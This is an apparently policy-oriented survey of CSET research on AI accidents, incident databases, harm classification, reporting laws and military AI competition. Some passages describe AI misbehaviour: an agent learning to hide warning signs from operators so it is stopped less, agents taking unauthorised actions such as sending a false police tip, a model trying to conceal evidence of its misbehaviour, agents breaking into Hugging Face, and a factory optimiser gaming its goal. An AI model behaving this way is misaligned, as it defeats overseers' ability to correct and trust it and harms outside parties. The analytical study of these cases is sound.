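In the phantom-launch scenario, U.S. Strategic Command has a system called Global Eye that scans gigabytes of data every second and can launch interceptors by itself. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon, which the system mistakes for a series of missile launches, and it fires. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. In a real incident in September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. The sensors fail in much the same way in both cases, but the fictional disaster happens because, to save a few seconds, no one checks the warning as Petrov did. A person making that check can also be wrong, as the crew of the *Vincennes* was when it misread a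 correct system.

In the wildfire story, a truck overturns on Interstate 15 during an evacuation near Los Angeles. Navigation apps detect little traffic on the side roads and send drivers there. The roads are empty because the residents have fled, and when the wind rises the fire traps the cars. In December 2017, California drivers complained that apps such as Waze had directed them towards real fires. Arnold and Toner class the accident in the story as a specification failure because the routing software does not account for fire. It is equally a robustness failure, because an empty road is a good sign on almost any day except during an evacuation. The choice of category matters mainly because each suggests a different remedy. An engineer could correct the specification by adding fire maps to the objective, or make the app more robust by having it stop giving advice when traffic looks abnormal.

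In the story, managers at a chip factory give software called Optimizr the goal "minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter". It sends strange commands to six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, and they overheat. With no chips to pack, the packaging line never starts, so it never has an outage. The story combines two kinds of incident. The program in the notes, which had taught itself to play Nintendo games, harmlessly gamed its score by pausing *Tetris* when it was about to lose. In the steel-mill attack, hackers caused physical damage through a plant's control systems. The combination is a little weak because Optimizr chooses its commands by simulating the factory, so it could have planned the overheating only if its simulation included a mechanical flaw that the engineers did not know about. It might have inferred the flaw from sensor data, but a reader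 could equally suspect bad luck.

### When accidents are more likely

Arnold and Toner expect severe accidents to be more likely under competitive pressure, in complex systems, in systems too fast for people to intervene, with untrained or distracted users, and where many places use the same model. On complexity they cite Perrow, a sociologist who studied nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a system with what Perrow called *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. In a system with *tight coupling*, each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack in which to stop. Small faults occur everywhere, but in a system with both properties, several will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design,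 even if they are rare.

Complexity means much the same thing in the brief as it does for Perrow. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might interact, while one with 1,000 parts has 499,500, too many for anyone to examine. Speed corresponds to tight coupling. In the first blackout scenario, an engineer's mistake lasts a few seconds, but by then the software has begun to shut down several power plants. Arnold and Toner list complexity and speed as separate dangers, but Perrow's claim is about the combination. People in a complex but slow organisation, such as a university, have time to recover from surprises, and a fast but simple system, such as a dam, fails in ways its operators can rehearse. Perrow's version would be more useful to regulators because they would have fewer systems to watch closely.

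Competitive pressure makes systems less safe before they enter service. Arnold and Toner use the example of the 737 Max, which Boeing rushed through development and testing to compete with Airbus. They infer that this haste led to the crashes, so a slower company would have been safer. Perrow also recognised pressure from owners, but thought even a careful company would eventually have accidents in a complex, tightly coupled system.

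He was also wary of blaming operators, whose mistakes often look obvious only afterwards. Arnold and Toner largely avoid this problem by also blaming the product. A system that answers questions in plain language looks simple, so users underestimate how much training they need, and even trained people lose concentration during long routine use.

Perrow's theory has least to offer on the danger of many copies of the same system failing together, because he dealt mainly with accidents in single plants, aircraft or ships. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different software, and each program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault in a given year. On average, one hospital a year will have a dangerous fault, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals use the same program, the average is still one a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that every hospital is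 affected at once. A hospital that considers only its own risk will see no difference.

Because extra safeguards can add complexity of their own, Perrow wanted society to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Scholars of high-reliability organisations disagreed, since aircraft carriers manage dangerous and complicated work with few serious accidents. Arnold and Toner accept Perrow's diagnosis, but none of their recommendations is to keep AI out of a particular use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on both schools and adds principles from AI safety to deal with the risks of increased intelligence. There was reason to add them, because the older theories grew out of reactors and ships, whose parts can fail in surprising ways but do not look for ways round their operators, as an intelligent system might.

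### A system that resists control

Arnold and Toner list reasons why a person who wants to intervene may be unable to. The last, which they cover in one sentence, is that a system "might even actively resist being controlled".

They allow for resistance that a system has learned in training, but the autopilot in their only illustration resists by design. As Flight 77 descends into Dallas, faulty wiring upsets its heading indicator and the autopilot banks hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a feature called "smart stabilization" softens sudden inputs, a sensible precaution against destabilising the plane. The plane crashes into a hotel and kills hundreds. Engineers could remove the feature with a software update, and the autopilot would not resist the change.

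Learned resistance would work differently. Suppose an agent earns 10 points in training for each finished task and nothing if someone stops it, and its operators stop one run in five. It averages 8 points. Suppose a variant of the agent hides the signs that alarm its operators, so they stop only one run in ten. It averages 9 points, so training favours the variant. Because nobody programmed the hiding, there is no line of code to delete. A better override switch, which the autopilot case might lead someone to ask for, would not help if the system had learned to keep people from using it.

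None of the brief's risk factors or recommendations specifically addresses learned resistance. By late 2026 federal agencies considered such behaviour a practical problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two agencies responsible for cybersecurity, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and to watch for channels through which an agent's model could be copied. The title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

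### Sharing information about accidents

Arnold and Toner wanted a government repository for reports of AI accidents and near misses, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database and the centres through which companies share intelligence on cyberattacks. They suggested that the government could encourage reports by protecting commercial secrets, setting a common format or requiring some disclosures.

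This proposal combines information sharing and incident reporting, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats separately. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. Companies may willingly share general lessons, but they have more reason to keep quiet about a particular embarrassing failure.

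The October 2026 guidance moves some way towards both. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set or the operator's oversight. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to share information about control incidents and near misses with the government's testing centre and the NSA. Sharing is voluntary unless the law already requires it.

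The definition of a control incident leaves out most of what the 2021 brief described. Of the brief's twelve scenarios, only the chip-factory meltdown comes close. The cancer app, for example, does what it was designed to do, but badly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, which may fill this gap. Incident databases and reporting laws have also developed outside these agencies.

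The guidance also offers little to outsiders whom an agent harms, as a security-company executive complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. By his count, about half reached an outside party. One agent sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in alarming potential victims, but the delay supports Arnold and Toner's case for a shared channel, because the police could not have known that other organisations were having similar incidents.

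### Research money, standards and tests

Arnold and Toner complained that almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI research went to safety. They welcomed a 2021 defence law that called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to invest in trustworthy AI, but questioned how much money would follow. They named no sum, so it is hard to say when the government has done enough. The budget of the government's testing centre gives some idea of scale, although it pays for evaluation more than research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts that budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Much of the best-known safety research now comes from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to study and what to publish.

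In 2021 there was no agreed definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a system for accident risk. The same defence law required NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, sets out how organisations should map the harms a system could cause, measure and manage them, and assign responsibility for this work. A bank that follows it will have a record of how it weighed the risk of wrongly refusing loans. However, the framework is voluntary and sets no limit on wrongful refusals.

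In a report for CSET, Narayanan and colleagues looked for models for AI standards in other fields, drawing on workshops held in 2022 about banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable building and medical devices. Regulators gave large banks a permitted range for the debt they hold as a buffer against failure, and banks typically chose the riskiest end because it was the most profitable. Regulators who permit a range of error rates for AI should therefore expect many companies to choose the worst one allowed.

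Medical device regulation shows the risk of exempting small updates from testing. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration clears a device faster if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Each new version may differ only slightly from the last, but the tenth may be very different from the device that was originally tested. If a regulator waived testing whenever an update raised the error rate by no more than a fifth, five updates could raise a rate of 1 percent to about 2.5 percent. This shortcut is even less suitable for AI, because developers adjust models constantly and cannot predict which changes will matter. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that agencies decide in advance which changes to a system or its surroundings should trigger a new test.

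They apply similar reasoning to the armed forces. The Defense Department tests its most expensive programmes most rigorously, with one threshold at about $3 billion, but a cheap AI tool that gives commanders bad advice can do great harm. They therefore say the department should base its thresholds on risk. Their first recommendation, meant to address the danger of many copies of one system, is that operators of critical infrastructure track how far their AI systems depend on others, as bank regulators do for banks whose failure could spread. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was already running inside products from Instacart and Snapchat, and any flaw in the model could reach the users of both.

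Arnold and Toner proposed a National AI Testbed, a digital platform where the government and companies could stress-test their systems. The closest equivalent is the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July. Organisations contribute data that nobody else can see, so developers cannot train on them, and NIST scores volunteers' models on the data. NIST started with three tests and results from a single model, and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. The scores will make models easier to compare, but they measure performance on tasks and may miss the rare failures that worried Arnold and Toner.

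A separate centre within NIST handles safety testing. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which started with a public workshop in November 2023, according to Tech Policy Press. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers that let it test models for national-security risks before release, according to NIST (2026).

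The centre is poorly equipped for the job. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In April its new director had lost the job within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre informally. Some observers hope this will bring it influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Most of Arnold and Toner's scenarios involve patients, drivers and residents, whom a testing programme built around cyberattacks and weapons could easily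 overlook.

Parts of the industry are now pressing for stronger standards too. In November 2026 the Chamber of Progress, a technology-policy coalition, urged the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). NIST, meanwhile, is asking whether its own standards work. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a proposal to judge them by their effects, as Narayanan and colleagues had recommended in 2023.

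### Working across borders

Arnold and Toner wanted the United States to work with its allies on AI safety through joint research, the International Organization for Standardization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Testing has become the most practical form of this cooperation. NIST lists joint work between its centre and the UK AI Security Institute, and key practices from an international network of bodies that measure advanced AI. Narayanan and colleagues had suggested a body with more leverage, an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, whose published lists press countries to act against illicit finance. They wanted talks on it to start in the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

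Arnold and Toner thought that accidents could even be a chance to engage with China, which faces the same risks. The U.S. testing centre had other priorities in March 2026, including tracking competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries and promoting its adoption abroad (NIST, 2026). The brief's idea is more plausible for some accidents than for others. An American utility would lose little by telling a Chinese one how bad data shut down its power plants. But the operators of a system like Global Eye could not explain what kind of glare deceives it without also telling a rival how to blind it.

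## Recording harm and reporting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), an online collection, is the best-known public record of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018 and runs the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that edits it. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of them, whereas aviation had become safe by studying its crashes.

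### The AI Incident Database and CSET's part in it

Anyone can submit a news article or other public report to the AI Incident Database. Editors review each submission and group all reports about the same event under one incident number. The database opened to the public in November 2020 and held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents by September 2023, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024).

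CSET's Zachary Arnold contributed to the first criteria for what counts as an incident, according to the AI Incident Database, and Heather Frase, who led CSET's research on assessing AI, served on the Collaborative's board. CSET's staff classified 100 incidents under a 2021 scheme. They then revised the scheme and, between June 2022 and June 2024, applied it to nearly 300 incidents, according to CSET's page for the project. They no longer classify incidents, but other researchers still use their categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database, and ten of its 13 kinds of harm derive from CSET's scheme.

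News reports are good evidence that a kind of harm has happened, and often of how it happened, but poor evidence of how frequently it happens. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives several reasons. In March 2023, more than 99 percent of the reports in the database were in English. Journalists prefer newsworthy harms. Companies rarely publish information about how they develop their systems, so the database probably misses many faults that appeared before release.

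Incidents also vary enormously in size, though each adds one to the total. Incident 101 covers thousands of Dutch families whom the tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud. Incident 80 covers one football match in Scotland, during which an automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, about twice as many as the AIID, probably because its editors define and gather incidents differently.

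The most serious gap is that nobody knows how much people use each system. Suppose the database lists 20 incidents for a chatbot with 100 million users and five for a hospital tool used on 100,000 patients. The chatbot has four times as many incidents, but the hospital tool's rate is 250 times higher, at 50 incidents per million people compared with 0.2.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) counts more than 1,200 incidents and suggests that the recent surge may mean current prevention efforts are falling short. She may be right, but if incidents doubled while use tripled, incidents per use would have fallen by a third. The count would also rise if more journalists covered AI, even if the systems stayed the same.

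### What counts as an AI harm

Readers of the same news report may disagree about whether it describes a harm or whether AI was involved. Hoffmann and Frase therefore define AI harm using four required elements. An AI harm occurs when (1) an entity, such as a person, a company or a piece of infrastructure, experiences (2) a harm event or harm issue that an analyst can (3) link directly to the behaviour of (4) an AI system.

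A harm is directly linked to an AI system only if it would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently, though AI need not be the only cause. The 2017 crash of a driverless train into a wall in Delhi does not meet this condition, because staff had neglected to apply the train's brakes after a maintenance check. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 does, because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late.

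Hoffmann and Frase let users of the framework define AI for themselves, because there is no agreed definition. CSET's own version for the AIID includes machine learning and excludes statistical formulas, hand-written rules and traditional automation. It leaves out a formula for estimating kidney function that doctors used for decades, although the formula understated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands. This exclusion suits a study of machine learning, but a policymaker concerned about patients has no reason to adopt it. The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently. One of Hoffmann's main examples in 2025 is software in Arkansas that turned answers to a health questionnaire into hours of home care, and she does not describe it as having learned from data.

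*Tangible harm* is material harm that a third party can observe and later confirm, such as death, injury, financial loss, or damage to property or the environment. *Intangible harm*, such as discrimination, psychological suffering or a violation of privacy, usually cannot be observed directly, though its effects may be visible. One kind can lead to the other, as when a person pays for treatment of psychological harm. Hoffmann and Frase separate them because people agree more readily about tangible harm, which makes the data more consistent. The distinction does not rank harms by seriousness, since the loss of a civil right is intangible but more serious than a scraped knee.

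CSET's version for the AIID is also stricter about who can suffer a tangible harm. The victim must be someone a researcher could in principle identify. For intangible harm, the victims need only share a characteristic. For instance, Google's advertising system showed more advertisements for criminal-record checks to people who searched for names common among Black Americans.

A *harm event* is harm that definitely occurred, while a *harm issue* is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. A *near miss* is a harm issue in which the harm was imminent. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue because the fault could hurt someone another day, but it is not a near miss. CSET's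 annotators made these distinctions only for tangible harm, because news reports seldom contained enough detail to make them for intangible harm.

### Coding a case

Two annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Annotators agreed most easily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms, for example over whether the referee in Scotland or the fans watching had suffered any.

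Many incidents did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The definition covered 14 of the 16 law enforcement incidents but only six of the 15 in education. Only two incidents involved defence, and one of them met the definition. That is very little evidence for an institute concerned with national security. Secrecy is a likely reason, since journalists rarely see military systems at work.

The database contains at least eleven incidents in which police arrested the wrong person after a faulty facial-recognition match. In a British immigration case, which Hoffmann describes in more detail, officials also acted on a match made by a machine. Immigrants could prove their competence in English by passing a test run by ETS, a testing organisation. ETS used voice-recognition software to find recordings in which one person had taken the test for several others, and invalidated a flagged test only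 if two members of staff agreed. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Reviewers declared more than half of these invalid and all the rest questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

An annotator would start with the *entity*. ETS gave the government the list of invalid tests, and the government used it to find the people who had taken them. The victims are therefore identifiable, as CSET's version requires for tangible harm.

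The next element is the *harm*. The government canceled visas, so this is a harm event. Wrongly depriving people of the right to stay in a country is an intangible harm to their civil rights. If reports showed that people had lost wages or tuition fees, the annotator would also record a financial loss, which is tangible. Applicants whose tests were only "questionable" are harder to code. If they lost nothing, they experienced at most a harm issue, but the annotators did not distinguish issues from events for intangible harms.

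The *direct link* holds even though ETS's staff made the final decision, because they reviewed tests that the software had flagged. An honest applicant would have kept her visa if the software had not flagged her test. The reviewers still share the blame. Finally, the software qualifies as an *AI system* if it learned from data to recognise voices, but not if it compared sounds using a fixed formula.

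The annotator would then record the system's level of autonomy as "human in the loop", because people had to approve each decision. This describes the procedure accurately but overstates how much the reviewers protected applicants. The software flagged 970 of every 1,000 applicants. If 100 of every 1,000 had cheated and the software had caught them all, about nine in ten flags would have been wrong. Reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, so at least 386 honest applicants in every 1,000 would have lost their results. Hoffmann thinks that automation bias probably influenced the reviewers, along with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The totals would have made the problem obvious, but a reviewer who judged one recording at a time had little chance to notice it.

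### Six ways in which AI leads to harm

Hoffmann's 2025 study sorts harms by how they came about, which the 2023 framework does not do. She first derived six "mechanisms" from recurring patterns in the more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated. She then tested them on a random sample of 200 incidents, because CSET had not chosen the original incidents at random and the database had grown by over 50 percent since the work began.

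| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system against the developer's intentions | Forum users who cloned celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | Somebody interferes with the system itself | Prompts that got ChatGPT to give instructions for crimes |
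| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or produces biased results | The Arkansas software, which miscalculated care for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | People working with the system do not correct it | The British visa case |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does harm in its setting | A gunshot detector in Chicago that drew police away from emergency calls |

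AI failures accounted for 89 of the 200 incidents, or 44.5 percent. Because the sample was random, the true share in the whole database is probably between 38 and 51 percent. That range does not apply to AI harm in the world, since the press probably covers spectacular misuse more than a staff schedule that makes workers' lives harder. Some harms, such as the effect of heavy AI use on education, never reach an incident database because they build up slowly without any single event.

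The categories also overlap. A jailbreak is an attack that often leads to misuse, and the British case involved both faulty software and poor supervision. In 48 of the sampled incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because outsiders did not know which model was involved. The difference matters for policy because a government might ban an app built to produce sexual images, but if users had misused a general image generator, its developer might have to restrict what it would produce.

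Harm by design includes harm from AI-enabled weapons. Hoffmann accepts that armed forces may lawfully use these against combatants, so the aim of policy for these weapons is to keep harm within agreed limits. She recommends rules on when people may rely on an automated decision, clear responsibility for each decision, and independent bodies that can investigate suspected violations.

Hoffmann concludes that safeguards aimed only at AI models will miss much of the harm, especially harm from integration and poor oversight. NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, is a strong example. Its maker describes the score as only one input to a doctor's decision, but many U.S. states require doctors to consult the programme before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the scores,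 and some patients who legitimately need medicine have gone without it. A more accurate model would help some of these patients, but doctors would still be under pressure to follow its scores.

Most of the remedies she suggests for these mechanisms don't involve changing the model. Before a city buys a gunshot detector, it could assess the likely effects with the people concerned, including those waiting for police to answer emergency calls. An agency that cuts home care could let recipients appeal quickly to a person. In Arkansas, neither the agency nor the vendor found the software's error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

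Her claim that harm "correlates only weakly" with a model's capabilities has less support. She gives many examples of harm from single-purpose systems, but measuring a correlation would require data on the capability and use of many systems, including those that caused no harm. Specialised systems were also in use for years before the most capable general-purpose models existed. The worst harms that policymakers fear from those models would be rare, so few past incidents would resemble them. Her examples do show that a rule covering only the most powerful models would not have applied to the Arkansas software or to NarxCare.

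### What CSET wants companies to report

News reports seldom identify the model behind an incident, but the company that runs it knows. In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed three channels for reporting incidents to an independent outside body. Regulations would require companies to report certain incidents, companies and professionals could voluntarily report others, and members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a simple channel of their own. One authority would set minimum requirements, and agencies could adapt them to hospitals, cars or banks.

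Their evidence for mandatory reporting comes from other industries. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state in a similar period. However, the voluntary system asked only for "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so the gap probably reflects its narrower definition as well as reluctance to report.

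The U.S. road-safety regulator NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes, and it then recorded 522 in less than two years. The order clearly gave the regulator information it had lacked, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts investigations and the other counts reports, and more of these cars were on the road in the later period.

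Dixon and Frase also credit New York's reports with a safety improvement. The state used them to write new procedures for preventing surgery on the wrong patient or body part, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. The reports may have helped, but with numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance.

Voluntary reports are still useful because nobody can define every new kind of failure in advance. Dixon and Frase cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report hazardous situations as well as unsafe events. They also want an investigative agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, and an equivalent of a flight recorder that would preserve a model's technical data and surroundings at the time of an incident. They expect companies to worry that such recorders could expose their secrets.

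Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, set out what a mandatory report should contain, with nine components.

| Component | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, psychological, or harm to rights or the public interest |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as biased training data, and others, such as weak governance or misuse |
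| Severity | Includes whether people can remedy the harm, how long it lasted and how many people were exposed |
| Technical information | Documents describing the system, its model and its data |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter and existing safeguards |
| People and organisations | Those who built or ran the system and those it affected |
| Response | Steps such as mitigating the harm or shutting the system down |
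| Ethical impact | An assessment using an international tool or set of principles |

In the British visa case, the technical documents might have been the most valuable part if they showed how often the software mistook two people's voices for one person's. A deported student would have no access to such documents, so members of the public could use a shorter form. CSET's summary of the brief recommends that an independent agency look for facts that are not apparent when someone first files a report.

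The form would not give regulators enough information to calculate incident rates. It records how many people an incident exposed to harm, but companies file it only when something goes wrong. Regulators would also need to know how much people used the system when nothing went wrong, as aviation regulators know how many hours airlines fly.

### Reporting duties now in law

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since required some reports. Their laws are narrower than CSET's proposal.

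| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applicable since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, less for deaths | High-risk duties postponed in 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 |
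| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to CSET's idea, because they depend on how people use a system. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers much the same harms as the international definition Dixon and Frase adopted in 2025, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a European country wrongly expelled people because of faulty voice recognition, the system's provider might have to report it once those rules apply. The American laws would not cover such a case unless it involved a frontier model. They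 select models mainly by the computing power used in training, an approach Hoffmann criticises.

McGregor points out that the EU and California require reports only in the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that no one has yet built the means to collect, analyse and distribute the data on a large scale. He also explains that companies volunteer little because a written account of how a product hurt somebody can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over addiction to social media, while about 2,000 similar cases awaited the outcome. A legal duty to report would override some of this reluctance, but a company might still write as little as possible unless the law kept its report out of court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries,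 treats the anonymity of reporters as a basic design choice.

McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This might make each company's products safer, but it would add little to the shared record he set out to build, because competitors could not learn from lessons that each company kept to itself.

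McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because agencies have long collected reports of software vulnerabilities and powerful companies resist that less than they resist a register of harms. Companies may also find security reporting familiar, since *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes several that were setting up AI incident teams, often with computer security staff. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go further and build the whole system around national security threats, with AI providers notifying a government agency. McGregor also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, because it defines a wide range of incidents and starts with voluntary reports.

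Researchers at CSET built their incident-reporting regime around harm to anyone, including welfare claimants and shoppers whom a camera mistakes for thieves, although CSET's mission might have suggested a focus on security. A regime that started with security would be easier to enact, but it would leave those people until last.

### Near misses and misbehaviour in a laboratory

CSET's 2023 framework can in principle record a fault that has hurt nobody. Hoffmann and Frase include problems that developers find in training or testing, such as self-driving cars' difficulty in snow. CSET's annotators also noted whether an incident happened during a developer's test in controlled conditions, but they relied on news reports, and journalists seldom hear about failed tests. The AIAAIC Repository excludes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

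The line between a near miss and a lesser fault also varies. Hoffmann and Frase say that a car running a red light at an empty junction is not a near miss, but in 2025 Dixon and Frase count an almost identical case, a car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are there, as a near miss. The difference matters because Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for near misses but voluntary for hazards, or unsafe conditions. If a fleet of cars ran 1,000 stop signs in a year and narrowly missed another vehicle in ten of those cases, the company would have to report ten events under the narrower definition and all 1,000 under the broader one, which would reveal the fault much sooner.

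Misbehaviour by a model inside a laboratory is even harder to code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, attempted to have evidence of its misbehaviour concealed. The model is an AI system and the link to its behaviour is direct, but an annotator would struggle to name an entity that suffered or nearly suffered harm. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but it lost no money or property. None of the intangible harms in CSET's version for the AIID fits, since these cover harmful content, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are easier to code because they had an outside victim.

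The mandatory form of 2025 has a similar gap. A near miss is an event that could have led to injury, disruption, a breach of rights or damage, but for luck or somebody's intervention. A model that hides evidence during a test may be far from causing any of these, so a developer could reasonably class the behaviour as a hazard and not report it. Hoffmann's six mechanisms have no separate category for such behaviour either. Her distinction between intentional and unintentional harm refers to people's intentions, so a model that deceives its overseers would probably count as an AI failure, like the Arkansas software. The Arkansas software only needed its calculations corrected, whereas developers of a deceptive model would first have to work out whether they could trust its behaviour in later tests.

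Here California's law goes further than CSET's proposal. It counts a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception and applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge. Loss of control of a frontier model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

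The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident by what agents do to their operators' limits and oversight, so a developer can recognise one before working out who might have been hurt. CSET's form already asks about existing safeguards, and with a small change it could also treat circumventing a safeguard as a reportable event in itself. A developer could then report a model that had disabled its monitor and leave the type of harm blank.

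## Reliable AI in the armed forces and competition between states

An army that conceals an AI failure may endanger the people who rely on the system and also mislead a rival government, which sees a missile launch or a dead radar screen but not the software fault that caused it. Much of CSET's military work concerns the danger of misleading a rival, which engineers cannot remove just by testing their own country's systems.

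### Competition and accidents

CSET's first safety brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (December 2019), treated accidents as a problem between governments. In it, Imbrie and Kania feared that military powers would rush to field unsafe, untested or unreliable systems to gain an advantage. A government that tests for longer bears the whole disadvantage of the delay but shares the benefit of fewer accidents with its rival, so both may deploy sooner than either would like. Leaders who believe they are in a race will feel pressure to deploy early even if they are wrong, which is one reason to be wary of the phrase "AI arms race". Imbrie and Kania thought the phrase could make matters worse and misdescribed AI, which is a set of techniques rather than a weapon. They also thought bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing may slow armed forces down.

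They proposed selective cooperation with China and Russia to correct misperceptions, clarify each side's policies and capabilities, and guard against unintended escalation. *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a CSET article, makes the same case and suggests adding AI safety to existing talks on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability. The armed forces could later discuss testing directly with each other. Militaries tend to assume the worst about one another, so even a routine exchange about test procedures might be useful.

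Advice on safety may also help a rival build better weapons. Suppose a rival has 10 autonomous systems, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, so it can expect one accident every five years. American advice halves the risk for each system, but the rival now trusts the systems enough to field 30. It can then expect an accident about every three years, and it has a stronger force. In this example, the advice reduces accidents only if the rival fields fewer than 20 systems.

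Imbrie and Kania acknowledged this trade-off but left for later research how much each country cares about reliability when it fields weapons. Their case depends heavily on the answer. The advice mostly improves safety if a government would deploy unreliable systems anyway, but it helps a government field weapons it would otherwise hold back if unreliability is what is stopping it.

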